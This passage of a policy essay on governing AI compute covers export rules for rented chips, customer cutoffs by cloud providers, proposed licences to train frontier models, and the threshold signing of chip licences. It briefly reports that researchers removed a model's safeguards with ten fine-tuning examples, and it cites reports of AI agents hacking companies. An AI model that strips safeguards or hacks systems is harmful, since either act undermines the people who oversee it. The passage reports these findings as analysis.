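That is about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting under the 2023 executive order. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, but they could still repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, in about 12 days. At the price Sastry and colleagues gave for 10²⁶ operations, three months' use would cost around $2.4 million, which many medium-sized companies could afford.

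Earlier US rules were looser. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule rescinds, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to closely examine data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s in their servers draw only about 1 megawatt. The new rule's limit is fixed in TPP, so it allows fewer chips as chips improve. A data centre exceeds it with 223 Nvidia B300s or four of Nvidia's latest 72-chip racks.

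It isn't clear whether each restricted customer has its own limit. Katten describes the limit as applying to a company, whereas National Law Review refers to companies in the plural. If BIS adds customers together, ten Chinese firms renting 76 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit, although none could do much alone.

Only companies with a link to a restricted country can trigger the licence requirement, but the data centre operator has to check every customer to find them. A Brazilian hospital or a Thai film studio, for example, may have to explain who owns it. The checks could therefore cover far more customers than BIS wants to stop, and many more than Egan and Heim's plan would.

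### What a government could do with the checks

The supplier or the data centre applies for the licence, so a customer who loses access to chips isn't a party to the decision and may never learn that anyone applied. She can lose access because of who invested in her company or who buys its models, even if her own work is harmless.

Providers will probably refuse many customers without an official ever reviewing the decision. A deliberate breach of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and one doubtful customer isn't worth that risk to a provider. Banks under similar pressure have dropped whole groups of customers, including charities that work in war zones. The Berlin start-up might lose its account because its founder was born in China, even though the rule doesn't make birthplace a ground for refusal. US penalties would have encouraged this discrimination without the government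 having ordered it.

Officials can also act against named customers. WilmerHale describes a new provision under which BIS may tell an individual company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain people or places. Because this notice is a private letter, investigators who discover a front company can act without warning its associates. An official could also use such a letter to cut off a firm he disliked while its competitors kept renting computing power. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may also respond to a government that tolerates evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

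Governments may also want to demand KYC files in secret. In a 2016 lawsuit, Microsoft said US courts had ordered it to keep quiet about 2,576 federal demands for customers' information in 18 months, and that 1,752 of the orders had no end date. It dropped the case in 2017, after the Justice Department tightened its policy on secrecy orders. The demands Microsoft described were mostly about criminal suspects, and many were no doubt justified. But customers can't challenge demands they don't know about, and a provider that has traced who owns a corporate customer has more to hand over than one that only took card details.

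Neither the November rule nor the 2024 draft covers Americans who rent chips in the United States. But an American provider that had built a system to check foreign customers could extend it to Americans fairly cheaply if a later law required it.

### What a provider could do

Cloud providers learn about rivals even without know-your-customer (KYC) checks. If an AI start-up triples its chip-hours, a provider that also makes AI models can guess that a competing model is coming. With KYC, the provider also learns the names of the start-up's investors, and perhaps of the customers for whom the start-up is training models.

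The November rule also gives the chip seller information. A small cloud company has to satisfy its supplier that its customer checks are adequate, and if it hands over names, it gives Nvidia a list of its best customers. Nvidia has run its own cloud service and could approach them directly. Nvidia already has location data from Fleet Intelligence, and it has reportedly told cloud providers to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese customers.

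A provider that wants to get rid of a customer can keep asking for documents until the customer misses a deadline. Katten advises data-centre owners to put audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, and lenders to expand the events that count as default. This is sensible legal advice, but an operator could also use the resulting clauses for illegitimate purposes.

### When providers have cut customers off

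In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political or ideological ends, though an earlier case had raised doubts about this. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove violent posts, while Parler alleged political hostility. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks.

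In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets had reported in August that the military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it. Microsoft said its review had supported parts of the report and its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It also said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A provider that can't read a customer's files may therefore still know enough to cut off service. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the August story.

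After protests by its own staff, Microsoft, a private company, decided what a foreign army could do with rented computers, though people who object to mass surveillance may well approve of its decision.

The dispute over Microsoft's services to the International Criminal Court in The Hague concerns pressure from a state. Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision remains disputed, but Khan lost his email after the US sanctioned him. The court has since said it will replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source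 product.

In July 2025, Microsoft also suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

None of these customers lost a cluster of AI chips, and only the Israeli case involved AI services. Still, it's no longer safe to assume that large providers stay out of politics, whether they act on their own judgement or under government pressure.

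### Remedies for a refused customer

Giving customers **reasons** for a decision takes little effort and makes other remedies possible. A customer who knows that the provider objects to one investor can dispute the facts or buy the investor out. A British banking case shows why reasons matter. In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage obtained internal papers showing that the bank Coutts had discussed his views before closing his account, though a law firm's review later found that the decision was mainly commercial. For contracts made since April 2026, British banks must generally give customers a specific explanation and 90 days' notice before closing an account. Reasons are harder to give when they would reveal an informant, but even then the provider could tell the customer whether the decision was its own or the government's.

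Notice before a cutoff gives a customer time to find another provider, but a dangerous customer can keep computing during that time. With 14 days' notice, 758 H100s could do another 4 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than GPT-3 took to train, and 20,000 H100s could do about 10²⁵. A regulator could therefore require long notice for small customers and let providers freeze the largest ones immediately, with a quick hearing afterwards.

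**Portability** is a customer's ability to move her work to another cloud provider. A finished model is easy to move. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about half an hour. A petabyte of training data would take nine days, and the customer must then find hundreds of free chips and perhaps rewrite software that she built around one provider's services. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and bans charges for switching from January 2027. A customer whose account has been closed also needs to retrieve her data, so a law could require providers to keep it available for 30 days. Portability protects customers well against a hostile provider but does little against a state, since a company that fails the American identity check in Singapore will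 probably fail it in Frankfurt too.

An appeal within the same company or agency corrects honest mistakes, such as confusing two firms with similar names, but it is a weak safeguard when the person hearing the appeal reports to the person who made the decision. Independent review is better, and it can work with secret evidence. Since 2009, people on the United Nations' al-Qaeda sanctions list have been able to ask an ombudsperson to examine their case. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the person is taken off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee objects or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

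A similar reviewer for cloud customers could order a provider to reopen an account, or tell BIS to reconsider a licence. The reviewer would need to decide within days, because Nayara got its email back about a week after suing, while Parler spent five weeks looking for a new host. Congress would also have to create the post, because export decisions are exempt from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies, and a customer who rents chips in Malaysia isn't the licence applicant.

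## Licences to train large models

A training licence is official permission that a developer needs before training a model above a set size. It would let a government decide who may use computing power to build the largest models, whereas cloud identity checks only show who is renting that power. No major government seems to require one. China comes closest, because companies there must pass an official security review before offering a chatbot to the public, though not before training the model.

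Supporters want licences because a dangerous model may be impossible to recall once it exists. Critics expect licences to protect today's largest companies and give officials a say in which of them prosper.

### Notification and permission

Existing laws mostly require developers to report information to the government. In the European Union, a company that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, New York is adding a registration requirement, and Illinois requires outside audits. Sponsors of three such laws defended them in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which cites reports of AI agents hacking real companies. These governments can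 punish developers that break the rules, but developers don't need their approval to start training.

The federal government asks for less. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Some bills in Congress would go further without requiring a licence to train. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in government tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects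 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike a licensing requirement, that bill would let developers begin without an official's approval and continue unless an official intervened.

The proposal closest to a training licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Each model would also need approval before release (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

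The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. But Trump could veto the bill and has resisted much lighter oversight. Its sponsors will also have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

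### How a licensing body would decide

A licensing body needs a threshold so that it doesn't have to review every student project. Whoever can change the threshold decides who needs permission. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would give this power to the new department's secretary. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, officials could change the threshold only through a rule that Congress approved, which would be slower but harder to use against one company.

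The developer then applies, describing the planned model, the data centre and its security. Wilkins reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would give the secretary complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure. Officials could delay an application by asking for more documents. If a start-up had rented 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 90-day delay would cost it about $4.3 million. A large company could use its chips to answer customers' questions in the meantime, but a start-up with one project might have no other use for its chips.

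The hardest part of a licence application is the evidence of safety, because the model doesn't exist when its developer applies to train it. An aviation regulator, by contrast, can examine a prototype aircraft. The developer can offer test results from smaller models, a plan to stop thieves from copying the weights, and a promise to stop training if dangerous abilities appear. Two careful officials could read the same evidence and disagree. A refused applicant could never prove that the model would have been safe, because nobody would have trained it.

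The licensing body can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. Under American drug law, a company may begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. The same rule for AI training would prevent officials from blocking a project by not responding, though an overworked office might let a dangerous project through by accident.

If a licence must be renewed, officials get another chance to refuse it. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters for AI companies would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones. Jayapal modelled the proposal on national bank charters, which a federal official grants. But requiring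 legislators' approval is closer to an older American system, in which a state legislature had to pass an act for each new bank. New York politicians used that system to reward their allies, and in 1838 the state opened banking to anyone who met published conditions.

Officials could also shut down an approved project. Tom's Guide reports that the department that Sanders and Casar propose could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines banned superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say today's best models already fit that description. An official could therefore threaten almost any leading developer with what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

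### The dispute over licensing since 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and powers to enforce them. Enforcement might include requiring licences to release the most advanced models, and perhaps to train them. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

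Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that governments have to license frontier AI and test it before harm occurs. The article reasons that insurers and owners can compensate the victims when a chemical plant explodes, but nobody can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills most of them. This is a strong argument for some check in advance, although a government could also require tests without choosing who may train large models.

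Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and his co-authors in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licences would leave the most powerful models with governments and a few companies, while the public got restricted access or none. That imbalance becomes more dangerous if AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, so pointing out how serious the risks are doesn't answer his argument.

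The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They expected training to become so cheap that officials couldn't stop unlicensed developers. They also thought that if only a few companies were licensed, everyone would rely on similar models, and one flaw could affect a large part of the economy.

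### How licences could protect incumbents

Licences could entrench large developers because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller ones. If, for illustration, every applicant had to spend $10 million on lawyers, security and tests, that would be 20 per cent of a $50 million project but 0.2 per cent of a $5 billion one. Flat penalties have the same effect. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. A year of fines would come to at least $365 million, more than seven times the cost of the smaller project.

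The next part of the argument is that established companies would help write the standards. They know the most about frontier models, and a regulator would struggle not to defer to them. Ball notes that this needn't involve corruption, because regulators and companies that work together every day can come to see problems the same way. He also doubts that Congress would fund a new regulator properly, since it left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with old computer systems and too little money despite bipartisan support for export controls. An agency without its own experts would depend even more on the companies' experts.

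A standard can exclude competitors without naming them. For example, a company that runs its model on its own computers can comply with a rule that developers must monitor how people use their models, but a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download usually can't. This effect may be unintended. Willison quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

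Finally, officials could favour or punish particular applicants. The US government has already controlled access to individual models without a licensing law. In mid-June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. The order covered foreign nationals, but according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort customers by nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the controls two to three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

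Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict some versions. Officials restricted both companies, so this isn't evidence that they favoured either, and they may have had good security reasons. But Nolan found few rules and little transparency, so a company refused permission next time would have little to compare its case with. Both cases concerned finished models, but if training had required a licence, officials could have stopped the companies from building them.

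The lobbying record only partly supports the entrenchment argument. Ball says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely sought rules to keep out competitors. He worries more that teachers' groups, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press a central regulator to hold back AI that threatened their incomes. OpenAI's record is mixed. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that could grant and revoke licences, but in 2024 his company opposed a California safety bill that didn't require licences.

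The best evidence on how licences might affect competition comes from the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology services used by more than 27,000 websites. Within a week, sites had cut the number they used for European visitors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Across all services, most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

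That law required no licence, so the study supports only the part of the argument about costs. The effects of training licences can't be measured yet, because no developer has had to apply for one. It is also too early to tell how many small developers will give up or sell themselves to larger ones under the state reporting laws, because California's took effect in January 2026 and New York's starts in January 2027.

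### How a fixed threshold widens

A threshold set in operations reaches smaller projects every year as computing gets cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index for a fall in hardware costs of about 30 per cent a year. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and that price fell at the same rate, then after five years they would cost

$100 million × 0.7⁵ ≈ $17 million

To keep covering only $100 million projects, officials would have to raise the threshold by about 43 per cent a year (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

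But raising the threshold would let developers train more capable models without a licence, because they also learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ball estimates this improvement at about 400 per cent a year, or fivefold. The table uses a more cautious fourfold gain.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed for the same ability | Cost of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
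| 0 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | $70 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | $18 million |
| 3 | $34 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | $540,000 |
| 5 | $17 million | 10^23 | $16,000 |

After five years, a regulator that had kept the original threshold would be licensing $17 million projects, many of them probably harmless, while missing a $16,000 project with the ability it was originally worried about. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would cover that project, but would also require many university laboratories to get licences.

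These are extrapolations, and either trend could stop. Chip shortages can also keep rental prices high while hardware gets cheaper. Still, the direction of the trends supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The best reply is that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models, so licensing those could give everyone else a few years to prepare before the same abilities become cheap.

The number of operations used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of its danger. Ball points out that thresholds designed before "reasoning" models missed some of the best systems, because their developers had added much of the ability after the main training run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, which is too little training for any licence to cover.

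### Exempting small developers

Lawmakers can exempt developers based on their revenue as well as the number of computing operations used in training. Illinois, for example, applies its law only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up below that threshold avoids the fixed costs of compliance, even if cheaper computing lets it train larger models. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet could also be exempt.

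Anthropic has proposed one way to close that gap. Its policy framework would cover developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft bill based on it, the government could block a model only for certain severe, near-term risks and only by asking a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend one.

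Anthropic is a large company helping to write the rules, which fits the entrenchment argument, but the rules would cost it more than they would cost its smaller competitors. It would gain protection against officials, who in June took its best models off the market without going to court. The draft would also override some state laws.

An exemption limits the number of companies exposed to official favouritism, but doesn't remove it. Ball's proposal would reduce officials' power further by letting developers choose among several private certifiers, which the government would authorise and oversee. Certified companies would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing certifiers might be less able than a single agency to shut out a developer. They would also have a reason to be lenient to attract business, and the proposal includes safeguards against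 that.

### Who would set the pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Signatories included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

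The companies want outside help because each fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a game in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each player does better by refusing. Competitors can't easily solve the problem among themselves, because an agreement to hold back production could break antitrust law. The statement doesn't specify who would decide the pace. If the US government did, it could use whatever powers Congress gave it alongside the discretion it had just used on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

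A rule that slows AI development may also protect the leading developer, depending on how it limits training runs. Suppose one developer's largest training run used 10^27 operations and a competitor's used 10^26. If nobody could exceed 10^27, the competitor could catch up. Suppose instead that each developer could at most double its largest run every year. If both did so, they would reach 8 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^26 after three years, and the leader would still be ten times ahead. A newcomer might have no previous run to double.

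Either rule would hurt some signatories' employers. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Anthropic could use some of that computing power to serve customers during a slowdown, but it would still owe the money if demand fell short. The statement is therefore hard to dismiss as just an attempt to keep out competitors, although a company with commitments that large would have strong reason to lobby over the details.

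## Dividing the signing keys among several parties

An office that signs operating licences for chips can shut down any user by refusing to sign. One remedy is to divide the decision among several key holders, so that none can act alone. The idea is older than AI chips. Sastry and colleagues compare it to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and Anderson and Fuloria wanted two parties to approve any takeover of customers' electricity meters. Whether dividing the keys protects chip users depends mostly on how many holders must sign and whether they decide independently.

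### How several parties sign one licence

In the simplest version, the chip stores a public key for each holder and counts the valid signatures on a licence. Under a k-of-n rule, the chip runs if at least k of the n holders have signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the code for applying such a rule to software updates. The device ignores signers not on its list, counts each holder only once and accepts the update when the count reaches k.

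A threshold signature does the same job with a single key that no holder has in full. Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any two of five holders should be able to use it. Whoever sets up the scheme draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16), (4, 19) or (5, 22). Any two holders can use their points to work out the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. A 3-of-5 rule would use a curve that takes three points to determine. Real schemes use enormous numbers, and the holders can sign together without reassembling the key.

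But whoever drew the line knows the key and could keep a copy. Better methods let the holders create the key together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes threshold schemes as distributing trust over how keys are created, stored and used. NIST is still collecting reference material on these schemes and published its first call for submissions in January (NIST, 2026).

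Separate signatures let a user who has lost her licence see which key holders signed, so she knows which ones to question or sue. A threshold signature usually doesn't show which holders took part.

### How many refusals stop a chip

If k of n key holders must sign for a chip to run, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop it, because that leaves only k − 1 holders to sign. Stopping the chip therefore takes five refusals under a 1-of-5 rule, three under a 3-of-5 rule, and one under a 5-of-5 rule.

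Suppose each of five holders wrongly refuses a harmless user with probability 0.1, and that they decide independently. The probability of a wrongful shutdown is then

- under 1-of-5: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001
- under 3-of-5: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009
- under 5-of-5: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

In the middle line, 10 is the number of ways to pick three refusers out of five, and 5 is the number of ways to pick four. Requiring all five parties to consent would shut down this harmless user about 41,000 times as often as the 1-of-5 rule.

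The order reverses for a dangerous training run. If each holder wrongly signs with probability 0.1, a 1-of-5 rule lets the run go ahead with probability 0.41, because one mistaken signature is enough. Under a 5-of-5 rule, all five holders would have to make that mistake.

| Rule | Refusals that stop a chip | Chance of shutting down a harmless user | Chance of licensing a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|
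| 1-of-5 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |

The 3-of-5 rule looks like a good compromise, but these figures are for a single decision. If licences came up for renewal every month and the holders decided afresh each time, a harmless user would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year. With weekly renewals, the chance would be 36 per cent. These estimates are probably too high, since a holder who has approved a user once will tend to approve her again.

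In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a speculative system of digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large training runs. They wrote that it could diffuse power, because nobody could start a risky run alone, but could also give enormous power to every party with a veto. The second effect is strongest under rules that require every signature, such as the weekly three-signature scheme proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

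The same arithmetic applies to lost and stolen keys. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandao, Davidson and colleagues) describes the aim as staying secure even if attackers have compromised f of a system's n components. Under 3-of-5, a thief with two keys can't forge a licence, and a fire that destroys two keys doesn't stop any chips. Under 5-of-5, destroying one key would permanently disable every chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups help protect against loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

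### FlexHEG's two thresholds

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the most detailed plan for sharing control between countries in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third report on the proposed FlexHEG security processor. They suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to run a chip, so a user could be disabled only if all of those states refused a licence.

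By contrast, they suggest that changing the rules, meaning the software that decides which computations a chip allows, should require signatures from all of a small group of major states, or at least from most participants.

The two thresholds differ because a chip stops if its licence isn't signed but keeps running under the old rules if a rule change isn't signed. With a 1-of-5 rule for licences and a 5-of-5 rule for rule changes, a state that wants to restrict somebody needs all four of the others to join it, either in refusing the licence or in signing the new rule.

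This protects users well against one hostile government, but it weakens the controls as a safety measure. In the arithmetic above, the chance that at least one of five states licenses a dangerous user is 41 per cent. If each state has a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting to a safety rule the world needs, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 41 per cent. Aarne and Petrie accept that under unanimity the most risk-tolerant state would set the whole system's risk tolerance. Their plan relies mainly on the rules already in the chips to prevent dangerous training, with licences as a supplement.

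Expiry dates complicate this. Aarne and Petrie want each version of the rules to lapse after, say, three months, so that users have to install updates. But then a failure to agree on the next version would lock every device, and any one state could demand concessions for its signature. They would therefore let a smaller number of states, perhaps just one, extend the current version. A state could then cheat by publicly signing stricter rules and secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions would make this harder, but with only three states, two of them could threaten to lock out the third. Another idea is for the signing devices to number everything they sign, so that a state couldn't approve two conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

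Ansari reports a proposal with a different threshold, under which FlexHEG licences would need approval from all or a majority of a set of governments. One government, or a few, could then shut users down by withholding approval. A chip owner would therefore learn very little from a treaty that promised "multilateral approval" unless it stated the number of signatures required. Aarne and Petrie also discuss letting each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing, so that countries falling behind could make the leaders slow down or share technology. Some proposals don't divide the power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would have a central authority issue the licences.

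Nobody has built a system for sharing control of training runs. Ansari finds no prototype and rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades. Plans to require several jurisdictions to agree before a chip can be disabled are also only concepts.

### Holders who act together

The low probabilities above depend on the holders deciding independently. If all five always decide the same way, because they are close allies or take orders from one government, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 0.1 under every rule. Under the 1-of-5 rule, that is an increase from 0.00001. Under the 5-of-5 rule, it is a decrease from 0.41, but only because the five holders act as one.

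Partial correlation does a lot of damage too. Suppose three of the five are allies who vote together, and the other two decide independently. The chance of a wrongful shutdown becomes

- under 1-of-5: 0.1³ = 0.001
- under 3-of-5: 0.1
- under 5-of-5: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the allies can grant or refuse any licence without the others. A wrongful shutdown is a hundred times more likely under the 1-of-5 rule than before, but still rare.

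Separate signatures can come under one person's influence. In US export licensing, for example, the four departments that approve the conditions for a chip sale all answer to the president. A chip that counted their signatures couldn't detect whether he had given all four the same order.

Holders might also act together for convenience. In Petrie's rough calculation, a million chips have 1,000 security blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials couldn't read that many, so each holder's computers would sign automatically unless the chip's owner was on a list of those to refuse. If the holders all copied one country's sanctions list, a single wrong entry would cause all five to refuse the same owner.

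Aarne and Petrie prefer to require unanimity for rule changes, mainly because states could collude. With a supermajority, a group of states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or force a leading AI country to share its technology. They expect any major state to demand enough votes to block changes alone. They put that number at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule, but this is one too few. If a rule needs 67 votes out of 100, a state with 33 can't block it because the other 67 votes can still pass it, so the state needs 34. They also mention the opposite view, that a supermajority should be able to overrule a state that is becoming too powerful.

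### A flaw and a blocked repair

Suppose a state secretly discovers how to remove the restrictions from FlexHEG devices, and the other states find out and write a fix. If every state must sign each update, the first state can block the fix by refusing to sign. It can then use its own chips freely while everyone else's stay restricted. If the current rules are about to expire and an extension also needs its signature, it can shut down its rivals' chips as well by withholding that signature.

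Aarne and Petrie say that the mere possibility of such a disadvantage might make shared rules unacceptable to many important states. Letting a majority extend the old version would keep the other states' chips running, but it wouldn't remove the flaw.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. A lower threshold would also make repairs easier to approve, but it would be riskier there. A chip can easily check that a number is within its range, but not that a long piece of new code is only a repair. If four of five states could approve an emergency fix, they could hide a restriction on the fifth in it.

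Requiring four of the five states to sign every update would prevent one state from blocking updates, but it would also let any four states impose rules on the fifth. No threshold solves both problems. Publishing the code of every repair, as FlexHEG's open design would allow, would at least give the fifth state a chance to find a hidden restriction and object before its chips had to install it.

### The manufacturer's update key

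Dividing the licence keys among several parties achieves little if the manufacturer can use its firmware key to change which keys the chip trusts. The firmware-based design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) would allow this. Even if the firmware required signatures from five governments instead of one regulator, the manufacturer could sign a new version that required only its own signature, without any of the governments agreeing.

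Carmakers already have this power over their customers' cars. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper about security chips in vehicles, describes a root key that the manufacturer controls and that authorises the keys used to sign firmware. Someone who compromised the signing system could send malicious software to many cars, which would accept it as genuine.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody steals or misuses the manufacturer's separate key to disable a user's chips. That risk is a thousand times the 0.00001 risk of a wrongful refusal under 1-of-5, and adding more licence holders wouldn't reduce it.

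With Petrie's off-switch, the manufacturer couldn't replace the licence keys, but it could still disable the chip. FlexHEG puts updates to the security processor under the shared rule, but the AI chip beside it has its own firmware. To close that gap, the key holders would have to approve every piece of firmware that could stop the chip, including ordinary security fixes. Urgent fixes would then take longer, and Nvidia would probably have to show its code to several governments. Nvidia could be one of the key holders, as long as its signature alone couldn't change the firmware.

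### States without a key, and states that leave

Most countries would have no key of their own, and a few major powers would sign for computers in dozens of other countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud regions, of which only 30 offer the graphics processors used for AI. It also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the United States' share of the world's AI cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 per cent.

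Under the 1-of-5 licence rule, a company in Kenya would need approval from only one of the five powers. That is much safer than depending on a single government, but a power that knew the other four had refused could demand a lot in return. Kenya's government would have no say over changes to the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key as a bloc, which would give the bloc the same veto as a major power where unanimity is required. The bloc would then need its own voting rule. If it needed 16 of its 30 members to agree and fewer did, it couldn't sign, which would have the same effect as refusing.

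A state that can make advanced chips has a stronger option, which is to leave and make chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually, giving the others time to react, and note that no state today has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. The technical report uses an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If chips without locks replaced the restricted ones at that speed, the shared keys would lose most of their power over the departing state in about four years.

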